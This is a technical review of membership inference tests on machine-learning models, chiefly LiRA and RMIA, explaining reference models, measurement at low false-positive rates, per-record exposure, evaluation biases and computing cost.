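# Membership inference with reference models: the LiRA and RMIA tests, their measurement at low false-positive rates, and their computing cost

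## What membership inference tests, and why one loss threshold is not enough

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record, such as a photograph, a hospital discharge form or a sentence, was in the data used to train a machine-learning model. The tester has the record and can query the trained model, but has no list of its training data. Privacy auditors use these tests to find out how much a model reveals about the people whose data trained it. Two of the strongest tests that need only the model's outputs are the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, and the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024) introduced in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. Both compare the model under test, called the target model, with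 other models that the tester trains. Applying a single threshold to the target model's loss takes much less computation, but the errors of that simpler test are the reason to train the other models.

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a small picture, and returns a probability for each possible label: 0.90 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and so on, adding up to 1. Its training data are inputs paired with their correct labels. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is

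loss = −log(p)

With natural logarithms, a p of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a p of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a p of 0.05 gives about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the loss on the training records. The loss on other records falls only to the extent that patterns in the training data carry over to them. Training records therefore end up with lower loss, on average, than comparable records from outside the training set, and membership inference uses this difference. A model overfits when the difference is large.

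The tester usually has black-box access, which means sending inputs and receiving probabilities, as a customer of an online service would, without inspecting the weights. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the question into machine learning with *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They ran tests on commercial Google and Amazon services that did not disclose what type of model they had built.

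### The membership game

Researchers define the task as a game between a tester and a challenger who trains the model. In the version that Carlini and colleagues and Zarifzadeh and colleagues both use, it goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a larger population of data and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set (a non-member).
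3. The challenger hands that record, with its correct label, to the tester.
4. The tester queries the target model, may draw more data from the population, and guesses which way the coin fell.

Members and non-members come from the same population, so the record alone should not reveal whether it was in the training set. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, made this exact by drawing the non-member from the whole population, accepting a small chance of picking a training record. In their version, the tester can do better than random guessing only by using the model.

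The game assumes that the tester has the complete record, its label, and data similar to the training data. A tester who wants to train models that imitate the target must also know its architecture and training algorithm or, as Shokri and colleagues allowed, have access to the same training service. An auditor inside the company already has all of this, but an outsider may have to guess some of it.

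Most tests return a score, and the tester flags as a member every record whose score passes a chosen threshold. Over many rounds of the game, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. If the test flags 300 of 1,000 members and 50 of 1,000 non-members, its TPR is 30% and its FPR is 5%. A laxer threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which lies on the plot's diagonal for a test that guesses at random. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member.

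### Why auditors run the test

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. Shokri and colleagues pointed out that if a hospital trains a dosage model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) acknowledge this danger for records of HIV or cancer patients but conclude that the tests are a weak threat under realistic conditions, partly because training data rarely cover a whole population, so several people may fit what the attacker knows about the target.

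Auditors also use the test to measure how much a model leaks about its training data, and that objection is less of a problem for this use. If a tester can win the game, the model must carry some trace of its training records. Zarifzadeh and colleagues therefore treat the ROC curve as a lower bound on leakage, because a better test might find more. A poor result doesn't show that the model is private, since the test may just be weak.

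The bound can also contradict a formal privacy claim. Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one training record multiplies the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Yeom and colleagues proved that against a model with this guarantee

TPR − FPR ≤ e^ε − 1

For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.105. The test in the example above had a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 5%, a difference of 0.25, so, sampling error aside, a training procedure with ε = 0.1 could not have produced that model.

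Membership tests are also convenient because they work on the model as it stands, whereas other ways of measuring leakage interfere with training, for example by planting special records in the data. This is why Carlini and colleagues call membership inference by far the most common audit. Regulators have also taken an interest. European data-protection law covers only personal data, so a company gains a lot if its model counts as anonymous. An opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) lists evidence of resistance to state-of-the-art attacks among the things a regulator may consider when judging whether a model is anonymous, and slides from the EDPB (2025) list membership inference as one of those attacks.

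The test is also part of data extraction, in which an attacker tries to recover training records from the model itself. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe such an attack on the language model GPT-2. The attackers generated many sentences, then ranked them by how likely each was to be memorized training text. Nearly all such candidates are non-members, so even a modest FPR would produce more false positives than correctly identified members.

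### From DNA mixtures to a single threshold

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. Genetic studies used to publish, for each of several hundred thousand positions in the genome, how common a given variant was among the participants. Geneticists assumed that such pooled figures hid the individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they did not. At each position they computed

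D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

where Y is the variant's frequency in one person (0, 0.5 or 1), M its frequency in the mixture or study, and Pop its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. If Y is 1, Pop is 0.40 and M is 0.41, then D is 0.01, a tiny nudge towards "this person is in the mixture". One position proves nothing, but the nudges add up over 500,000 of them. The method picked out people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

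Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009) recount in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to the pooled data. Ten years later the NIH reopened access to most of it. Green (2018) announced the change in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* and knew of no reported case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, except in research meant to show it was possible.

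Shokri and colleagues extended membership inference to classifiers. They trained between 10 and 100 "shadow models" per dataset to imitate the target. Because they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could label its outputs "in" or "out" and train an attack model to tell the two apart. On shopping records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against models from Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. However, the attack model learned what outputs for members of a given class look like in general, but not how models respond to any single record.

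Yeom and colleagues then showed that a much simpler test could come close to the shadow models' results. It queries the model once and counts a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold, which can be the average training loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 69.4% of the records this test flagged were members, compared with 72 to 74% for the shadow models. Both tests flagged over 99% of members. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version, with 87.4% for the simpler test and more than 99% for the shadow models.

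The CIFAR-10 figures come from equal numbers of members and non-members. The single-threshold test catches nearly every member, but only 69.4% of the records it flags are members, so it must also flag about 44% of the non-members. The same calculation gives 35 to 39% for the shadow models. With false-positive rates this high, neither test could support a claim about one person's record.

### Easy records and hard records

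A single loss threshold applies the same cutoff to every record, regardless of how hard the record is to classify. A sharp photograph of an aeroplane against a blue sky gets a loss near zero from any competent classifier, whether or not it was in the training data. A blurred frog at an odd angle may have a loss of 0.5 even under a model trained on it. A threshold of 0.1 therefore labels the aeroplane a member and the frog a non-member, whether or not either was in the training data. Watson and colleagues identify this confusion of easy non-members with hard members as a main cause of false positives.

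Carlini and colleagues showed the problem by training 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each of four images, they plotted the losses of models trained on the image separately from the losses of models trained without it. They chose images that differed in their loss when left out of training, which separates typical images (inliers) from unusual ones (outliers), and in how far training on them could lower that loss.

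| | Inlier | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to fit | Low loss when left out, very low when trained on | High loss when left out, very low when trained on |
| Hard to fit | Low loss when left out, but not very low even when trained on | High loss when left out, still raised when trained on |

No single loss cut-off works for all four images. A cut-off low enough to exclude the easy inlier when it is a non-member would miss both hard images when they are members. Membership changes the loss of the easy-to-fit outlier a great deal, but it changes the easy inlier's loss so little that even a well-designed test may have almost no signal to detect. Carlini and colleagues observe that a global threshold can do little more with confidence than rule out high-loss records as members, and in their measurements it identified practically no members at a low FPR.

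Some records can be exposed even when the average gap between training and test performance is small. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) studied models that did not overfit. Among 20,000 images of handwritten digits, it found 16 whose membership could be inferred with a precision of 93% (the share of positive calls that were right) in about 74% of the models. Sixteen records in 20,000 barely affect an average, but when records are about people, the exposure matters to those people.

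### Reference models, IN and OUT

The remedy is to compare the target model's output on each record with other models' outputs on the same record. The tester trains these other models, called reference models, to learn how models like the target behave. Many papers use the older name, shadow models. For a given record, IN models are reference models trained with the record, and OUT models are those trained without it. Long and colleagues used OUT models to work out which outputs to expect for a non-member, then checked whether the target's output was consistent with them.

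Watson and colleagues subtract a record's loss on the target from its average loss over the OUT models, a method they call difficulty calibration. If the aeroplane averages 0.02 over the OUT models and also has a loss of 0.02 on the target, its score is 0. If the frog averages 3.0 and has a loss of 0.5 on the target, its score is 2.5, so it now looks more likely to be a member than the aeroplane, despite its higher loss. In most of their experiments they trained only one reference model, and on CIFAR-10 that was enough to raise the AUC of the loss test from 0.676 to 0.731. On a small set of German credit records, the AUC rose from 0.542 to 0.648. But on CIFAR-100, in models trained without altered copies of the images, it fell from 0.911 to 0.903.

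*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports that subtraction raises the scores of some non-members with medium or large losses, which the plain loss test would have correctly rejected. Suppose a hard record has an average loss of 3.0 over the OUT models and a loss of 1.5 on a target that never trained on it. Its score is 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is higher than the scores of many members. How strongly that score suggests membership depends on how much the record's loss varies between OUT models. If the loss ranges from 1 to 5, a loss of 1.5 is not unusual, but if it always falls between 2.9 and 3.1, a loss of 1.5 is very hard to explain unless the record was a member.

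The tester needs the spread of the OUT models' outputs as well as their average. IN models, whose training data includes the record, show what the output looks like when the record is a member, so the tester can check which group the target model's output resembles more. LiRA does this by fitting a normal distribution to each group's outputs. The drawback of IN models is that the tester cannot train them before knowing which records to test.

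## Measuring success at low false-positive rates

Many papers measure how well a membership test works by its balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members, or by its AUC. Both are averages over the whole dataset, so a test can do fairly well on them without reliably identifying a single member.

### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

Carlini and colleagues make the point with two imagined attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Attack A's accuracy is

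0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005

so the two attacks tie at 50.05%. Attack B is practically useless, because its guess about any given person is hardly better than a coin flip. Attack A completely exposes one person in a thousand, or 100 people in a dataset of 100,000 patients. The AUC hardly registers this either, since Attack A's is only just above 0.5. The AUC gives every FPR equal weight, and more than half of the area usually comes from FPRs above 50%, where nobody would use the test.

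Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed member and a wrongly flagged non-member. For an attacker extracting training text from a language model, a miss loses only one sentence, while false positives make all the text the attacker collects less trustworthy.

The single-threshold loss test shows the same problem on a real model. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using standard techniques against overfitting, and kept the other 25,000 as non-members. The loss test had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Yet of the 500 pictures with the lowest loss (1% of the total), which the test ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, as the test predicted. At an FPR of 0.1% the test's TPR was 0%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. It fails at low FPRs because easy non-members,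 like the aeroplane against a blue sky, also have low loss.

Ranking tests by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. In the same comparison, the loss test was 59.4% accurate, while the method of Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about the most unusual records, was 53.5% accurate. But at an FPR of 0.1%, their method found 2.2% of the members and the loss test found none.

### TPR at a fixed FPR, and the logarithmic ROC curve

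Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed low false-positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Unlike an attacker, the evaluator knows which records are members, and can set the threshold by ranking the non-members by score. With 25,000 non-members and an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is just below the 25th-highest score. At this FPR, LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, which is 2,100 of 25,000 members identified with 25 false positives. Random guessing would identify about 25 members with the same number of false positives.

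A low-FPR result can also test a formal privacy claim much more strictly. Differential privacy caps the ratio of TPR to FPR at e^ε and also limits the difference between them. LiRA's balanced accuracy in this experiment was 63.8%, so TPR − FPR was 0.276, which rules out any ε below about 0.24. The low-FPR result gives a ratio of 84, which rules out any ε below about 4.4. Both figures ignore sampling error, but they come from the same test on the same kind of model.

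A single point on the ROC curve is useful for comparing tests quickly, but Carlini and colleagues also ask for the full curve, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary plot puts every FPR below 0.1% in the first thousandth of its width, so a strong test and a useless one both seem to start in the bottom-left corner. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 0.001% to 0.01% is as wide as the step from 10% to 100%. Random guessing still follows the line TPR = FPR, so readers can see where a test falls below it.

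Researchers prefer the true-positive and false-positive rates to precision because precision also depends on what share of the tested records are members, which the tester often doesn't know.

### How many non-members a claim needs

At low FPRs, even a large test set yields very few errors. The table assumes that the errors are independent and uses 95% confidence.

| Claimed FPR | Expected errors in 25,000 non-members | Non-members needed if the test makes no errors | Non-members needed to expect 25 errors |
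|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 | about 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.5 | about 30,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.25 | about 300,000 | 2,500,000 |

When a test makes 25 errors on average, the count typically varies by about 5 (the square root of 25) from one sample to the next, so the measured FPR is accurate to within about a fifth. At an FPR of 0.001%, the expected count is 0.25, but a single run can only measure an FPR of zero or at least 0.004% (one error in 25,000). Carlini and colleagues repeated each CIFAR attack ten times, which raises the expected count at 0.001% to 2.5, still very few errors from which to estimate a rate.

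An attack's FPR may be above zero even if a test produces no false positives. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, so zero false positives in 25,000 trials is compatible with an FPR of about 0.012%. An auditor with only 500 non-members can't claim an FPR below 0.6% at 95% confidence. These are best-case limits because they assume independent trials. All the scores usually come from one target model and the same reference models, so false positives may cluster.

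The same limit applies to the TPR at zero FPR, which Zarifzadeh and colleagues use throughout their comparison of RMIA with LiRA. This measure places the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member and reports the share of members beyond it. It is appealing because it describes members that an attacker could pick out without any mistakes, but the FPR is known to be zero only for the non-members in the sample. With the 25,000 non-members in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the true FPR is probably below 0.012%, but not necessarily zero.

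TPR at zero FPR also depends on a single record, the highest-scoring non-member, because its score sets the threshold. One non-member with an unusually high score can eliminate most of the TPR. Adding non-members can raise the threshold but never lower it, so a larger evaluation tends to give a lower TPR. Two values of TPR at zero FPR are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of non-members.

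### An average can hide the most exposed records

Even a well-measured TPR at 0.1% FPR describes a dataset and not a person. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence they call "name and shame". It publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a dataset of |D| records, no attack on it can do better than

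TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

so the defence looks more private with every record added, while the named person has no privacy at all.

Against ordinary models, LiRA can succeed far more often on some images than on others. Aerni and colleagues measured its success on each of CIFAR-10's training images separately, using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of those images. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was about 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images included mislabelled ones, such as people labelled "truck", and unusual ones, such as a boat on land.

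Few auditors can train 20,000 models. Each target model gives only one trial per record, so the number of models times the number of records has to be well above 1/FPR. Standard evaluations use one model and many records, so their result is an average over the records. As a compromise, Aerni and colleagues gave 500 images random wrong labels, put each one into the training data of 64 models at random, and measured the test's success on those images alone. The TPR came close to that of the most exposed image. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead gave a TPR of only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

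Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, took a cheaper route on seven clinical datasets, with 200 target models for each. For every record they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the models' outputs, separately for models trained with and without it. If both groups are normally distributed, the record's own AUC is

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

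where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Some patients had nearly perfect AUCs even though the ROC curves for whole datasets stayed close to chance. Knolle and colleagues report that evaluating the whole dataset at an FPR as low as 0.01% did not reveal the problem either. In the largest model they trained on skin images, about one record in ten had an AUC of 0.95 or more.

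Like any AUC, a record's own AUC can be high even when the TPR at a low FPR is not. If the two groups have equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of only about 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. The record is much more exposed than most, but an attacker who keeps the FPR that low would still miss it in most of the models trained on it.

### One threshold gives different records different error rates

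*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators do when they can't train enough target models. Even 4,096 models yield few false positives per record at a low FPR. About half will have trained without a given record, so an FPR of 1% for that record means about 20 false positives, and 0.1% means about two.

Evaluators' usual shortcut is to pool the scores of all records, from all target models, and choose a single threshold. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the pooled FPR is then the average of the individual records' FPRs, and the pooled TPR is the average of their TPRs. A pooled FPR of 0.1% could therefore mean 0.1% for every record, or 1% for a tenth of them and zero for the rest.

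LiRA's scores are prone to this. Its score is a likelihood ratio: the probability density of the target model's output among IN models, divided by its density among OUT models. Suppose both groups are normal with the same spread, and the threshold is a ratio of about 150. The chance that a non-member passes depends on how far apart the two averages are:

| Distance between the averages | Chance of a false positive |
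|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | about 2 in 100 million |
| 3 standard deviations | about 8 in 10,000 |
| 6 standard deviations | about 6 in 100,000 |

In the experiments, pooling made the average TPR look too high. This is expected, because a common threshold on the likelihood ratio allows more false positives on the records where doing so yields the most true positives. Requiring the same FPR for every record removes that advantage. The pooled figure is still a fair measure of success in the membership game, where the challenger draws the record at random, but it is misleading to read "0.1% FPR" as the chance of falsely accusing a particular person.

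The correction needs no extra models. LiRA works with the rescaled logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For each record, the evaluator takes the target model's rescaled logit, subtracts the OUT models' average and divides by their standard deviation, then flips the sign if the IN average is below the OUT average. Non-members' scores then roughly follow a standard normal distribution for every record, so a threshold of 3.09 gives each record an FPR of about 0.1%. The version of LiRA that uses only OUT models does essentially the same thing.

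The corrected score has two drawbacks. If the IN and OUT outputs have different spreads, a threshold on it is no longer the most powerful test. The FPRs also match only to the extent that the outputs are normally distributed, which is hardest to check three standard deviations from the mean.

Jälkö and colleagues tested the correction on census records and on CIFAR-10, using pretrained models that they adapted to small training sets. For the true value, they used the average of separately measured TPRs from 4,096 models at an FPR of 1%. Plain pooling overstated this value in every setting, while the corrected scores gave estimates close to it with as few as 64 models. This is consistent with Aerni and colleagues' results, because a pooled TPR can be somewhat too high for the average record and still be far too low for the most exposed one.

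### Training sets drawn from one pool look too alike

The other shortcut is to take all the training sets from one dataset. In the game, the challenger draws each training set afresh from the population. In practice, evaluators train each model on a random part of the dataset, usually half. Any two of these halves share about half their records, so the models differ less than they would if each training set were drawn afresh.

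Sampling theory gives the approximate size of the effect. If each model trains on N records from a pool of N₊, the variance of the outputs shrinks by the factor

f = 1 − N/N₊

With half the pool, f is 0.5, and the standard deviations are about 29% too small. The gap between IN and OUT models, measured relative to the spread, then appears 1.41 times its true size. A record with a true AUC of 0.80 would appear to have an AUC of 0.88.

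The simple correction divides the variances by f. The evaluator must also spread out the target models' scores by multiplying each score's distance from its group's average by 1/√f. That step requires knowing which target models trained on the record, so it can be used in an evaluation but not in an attack.

Some of the variation between models has nothing to do with the choice of records, such as the random numbers used in training, and the simple correction wrongly enlarges that part too. Jälkö and colleagues therefore also split the variance in two:

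observed variance = f × (variance from the choice of data) + (all other variance)

Training models at two or more values of N/N₊ gives enough equations to solve for both parts of the variance. If the observed variance is 1.8 when f is 0.9 and 1.4 when f is 0.5, the data part is (1.8 − 1.4)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.0 and the rest is 0.9, for a corrected total of 1.9. The simple correction at f = 0.5 would have given 1.4/0.5 = 2.8, making the record look safer than it is.

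To measure the bias, they computed the AUC of 100 records using models whose training sets came from a much larger population, and compared it with estimates from limited pools. The uncorrected average AUC was too high, and the error grew as the training sets took up more of the pool. On images of tissue samples, either correction brought the average close to the right value. On census records, the simple correction overcorrected when N/N₊ was large, and the split version stayed closer to the right value. Correcting the pooled TPRs lowered them too.

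Jälkö and colleagues recommend applying at least the simple correction to every evaluation that uses reference models. This advice applies to much of the literature, since the main LiRA and RMIA experiments both train on random halves of a fixed dataset. It is unclear how much the correction would change their results, because the experiments on this bias used pretrained models and training sets of about 1,000 records. A large network trained from scratch may vary more for reasons unrelated to its data, which would make the bias smaller.

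### The case against the measure

TPR at a very low FPR is noisy even in a correctly run evaluation. In tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues on ten CIFAR-100 target models, RMIA with IN and OUT models had an average AUC of 91.01%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Its TPR at zero FPR averaged 7.78%, with a standard deviation of 3.03 points. An auditor testing only one target model could easily have measured 5% or 11%. At very low FPRs, a gap of one or two points between tests means little unless it holds across many target models.

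The TPR also doesn't show whether a second run would flag the same members. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) tested this by repeating attacks with different random choices. For most attacks, fewer than 10 members were flagged by every run at an FPR of 0.1%, and fewer than 50 at 1%. The exception was the loss test, which involves no randomness. Precision was higher among the records on which the runs agreed, so repeating a test is useful when the question is about particular people.

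Jiménez-López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage*, object that the meaning of a "low" FPR depends on the test set. An FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false positives on CIFAR-10, but none on their own test sets of 30 records. They also worry that small percentages make leaks look negligible, when 2.2% of 25,000 members is 550 records. They propose counting true positives on a logarithmic scale, at zero false positives and again at a small number of false positives that grows slowly with the size of the test set. At zero false positives, they declare a severe leak if there is even one true positive. This threshold is far too low, because with equal numbers of members and non-members, a test that assigns scores at random will rank a member first half the time. Reporting the numbers of false positives and non-members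 next to the percentages would address most of their objection without a new scale.

A single operating point also leaves out the rest of the ROC curve. On the CIFAR-10 model, the loss test has a balanced accuracy of 60%, so TPR − FPR reaches 0.2 somewhere on the curve, which is enough to rule out differential privacy with an ε below about 0.18. The same test has a TPR of 0% at 0.1% FPR, so an auditor who checked a claim of ε = 0.1 using only that result would miss the violation.

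As a compromise, *LeakBoost* (2026) proposes the partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to some low FPR. It depends less on the exact threshold than a single TPR does, but it can't make up for a shortage of non-members. Up to an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, it still depends on the same 25 highest-scoring non-members.

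## Training the reference models: design, mismatch and cost

Nearly all the computation in LiRA or RMIA goes into training the reference models. The basic version of LiRA tests one record at a time. The tester draws a dataset from the population, uses it to train a pair of models, one IN and one OUT, and repeats this until there are enough to compare. With 128 pairs per record, testing the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set would take 12.8 million training runs.

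### Half in, half out

Carlini and colleagues get by with 256 runs, because they reuse every model for every record. They start with a pool of records and train K models, each on a random half of the pool, so that every record is in exactly K/2 of the training sets. With four models and six records, the assignment could look like this:

| Record | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
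| A | IN | IN | OUT | OUT |
| B | IN | OUT | IN | OUT |
| C | IN | OUT | OUT | IN |
| D | OUT | IN | IN | OUT |
| E | OUT | IN | OUT | IN |
| F | OUT | OUT | IN | IN |

Model 1 is an IN model for record A and an OUT model for record F. For a real dataset, the tester can pick K/2 of the K models at random to train on each record. With 50,000 records, each model then gets 25,000 of them, give or take a hundred or so.

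The shared design makes the comparison noisier because the two models in a pair differ in many records besides the tested one. In the basic version, they differ only in the tested record. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, note that this weakens the test on individual records when K is small. They accept this because they aim to measure how much a training procedure leaks, not to decide whether a particular record was in the training data.

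The design also lets a researcher use any of the K models as the target and the others as its reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained 256 models and used each as the target once, which shows how much the results vary between targets.

### Records outside the pool

An online test of a record outside the pool requires training new models. None of the K existing models trained on that record, so they are all OUT models for it, and the test also needs IN models. The tester can add a batch of new records to the pool at once, but each batch takes at least K/2 more training runs. With K = 256, ten batches arriving at different times would need at least 1,280 new models.

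An offline test avoids this by using only OUT models, which the tester trains once, before knowing which records to test. Testing each later record requires only queries. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, call the online and offline settings "adaptive" and "non-adaptive", because in computer science an "online" algorithm usually answers requests as they arrive, which is closer to what the offline test does.

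The realistic setting depends on who runs the test. An auditor inside the company has the training data and can put all of it in the pool from the start, so the online test needs no extra models. An attacker extracting text from a language model can't train new models for every candidate sentence. With such uses in mind, Zarifzadeh and colleagues regard online attacks as only a proof of concept.

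Researchers disagree about how much power LiRA loses offline. Carlini and colleagues found that, with the same number of models, the offline test's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower than the online test's. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code and found the offline test much weaker. In a 2026 retest on CIFAR-10, Jebreel and Sánchez measured a TPR of 10.3% online and 3.3% offline, although their offline test used only the 128 OUT models for each record.

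### What the models cost

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR model. At that speed, training 256 models takes about 26 hours on one machine. For ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained only 64 models and did not repeat the attack.

More recently, Du and colleagues reported that LiRA with 256 models took 5.8 hours on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 hours on CIFAR-100, using eight A100 graphics processors. That is about 47 and 82 processor-hours, or 11 and 19 minutes per model on one processor.

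The general formula is

cost = K × T + (K + 1) × R × q × t

where T is the cost of one training run, R is the number of records to test, q is the number of versions of each record that the tester sends to each model, and t is the cost of one query. The extra 1 is the target model, which the tester queries but doesn't train. An online test adds at least (K/2) × T for every later batch of records from outside the pool.

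Training the reference models usually takes much more computation than querying them. Suppose each CIFAR-10 model trains on 25,000 images for 100 passes, which is 2.5 million image presentations. As a rule of thumb, training on an image takes about three times as much computation as querying the model on it, so one training run is equivalent to 7.5 million queries. Testing all 50,000 images takes 50,000 queries per model, less than 1% of the computation used for training. If the tester also sends mirrored and shifted copies, for 18 versions of each image, the total is 900,000 queries per model, or 12%. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, Du and colleagues measured about 10 seconds of querying for offline LiRA and 50 seconds for RMIA, while training the 256 models took more than two hours.

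Because the reference models should resemble the target, each takes about as much computation to train as the target did. A test with K = 256 reference models therefore takes roughly 256 times as much computation as training the target. This hardly matters when the target trains in six minutes. But training computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples processed, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, needs about a hundred times as much, and the tester still needs the same number of reference models. If the target took a week to train on a computing cluster, 64 reference models would take 64 weeks on the same cluster. The runs are independent, so 64 clusters could finish in a week, but the total computation would be the same.

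*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) reports that LiRA needs hundreds of models. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), training even dozens is impractical for large modern models or datasets, and the need to retrain is still the main obstacle to routine audits. For large language models, training a single reference model may take too much compute.

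### When the data do not match

An outside tester has to guess what data the target was trained on. In most experiments the reference models share many training records with the target, but a real attacker would probably have different records from a similar source.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether this matters with CINIC-10, a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. They trained a target and 128 OUT models on 50,000 images each. LiRA did just as well when the reference models shared no training records with the target. But when the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference models trained only on the ImageNet pictures, the TPR fell at low FPRs. The AUC was much higher than before, and they could not explain why.

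Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024, with target models trained on CIFAR-10 and reference models trained on CINIC-10. All the tests in the table are offline. "Matched" means that the reference models were also trained on CIFAR-10.

| OUT models | Test | AUC, matched | AUC, shifted | TPR at 0.01% FPR, matched | TPR at 0.01% FPR, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA | 53.2% | 54.5% | 0.48% | 0.06% |
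| 1 | RMIA | 68.6% | 64.8% | 1.19% | 0.06% |
| 4 | LiRA | 54.6% | 55.2% | 0.97% | 0.03% |
| 4 | RMIA | 71.0% | 66.8% | 2.91% | 0.22% |

They conclude that RMIA remains effective when the data shift, and its AUC supports this, since it dropped by only about four points and stayed well above LiRA's. But RMIA also lost more than 90% of its TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. An attacker who needs confident answers about individual records would get very few from either test. In both studies, the AUC reflected little of the loss in TPR at low FPRs.

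In a more recent retest, Du and colleagues trained reference models on CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures and attacked a CIFAR-10 target with their own offline method, which uses similar records in the reference models' training data to estimate how a member would behave. The attack's performance also fell noticeably, especially its TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

### When the training recipe does not match

The tester must also choose the reference models' architecture (the layout of the network), optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Carlini and colleagues varied each of these for CIFAR-10 targets, using online LiRA with 64 reference models, and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

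The architecture experiments covered three sizes of a simple convolutional network and three of a Wide ResNet, a stronger type of image classifier. The attack worked best when the reference models had the target's architecture, but a similar one, such as a Wide ResNet of a different width, worked almost as well. The choice between three common optimisers made very little difference.

Augmentation mattered most. The options were no augmentation, mirroring, mirroring with small shifts, and mirroring with small shifts and cutout, which blanks out part of the image. A wrong guess about augmentation harms the test in two ways in this experiment, because the tester uses it both to train the reference models and to choose which altered copies to send to the target.

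They then attacked models that someone else had trained and published. These models had trained on all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images. To match them more closely than half-size training sets would, each of the 256 reference models trained on 50,000 images drawn at random from the full 60,000, using the published training code. Each image therefore had about 213 IN models and only 43 OUT models. Against a ResNet-34, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 5% with reference models of the same architecture and 4% with a smaller or larger ResNet. With 10,000 non-members, that FPR allows only ten false positives.

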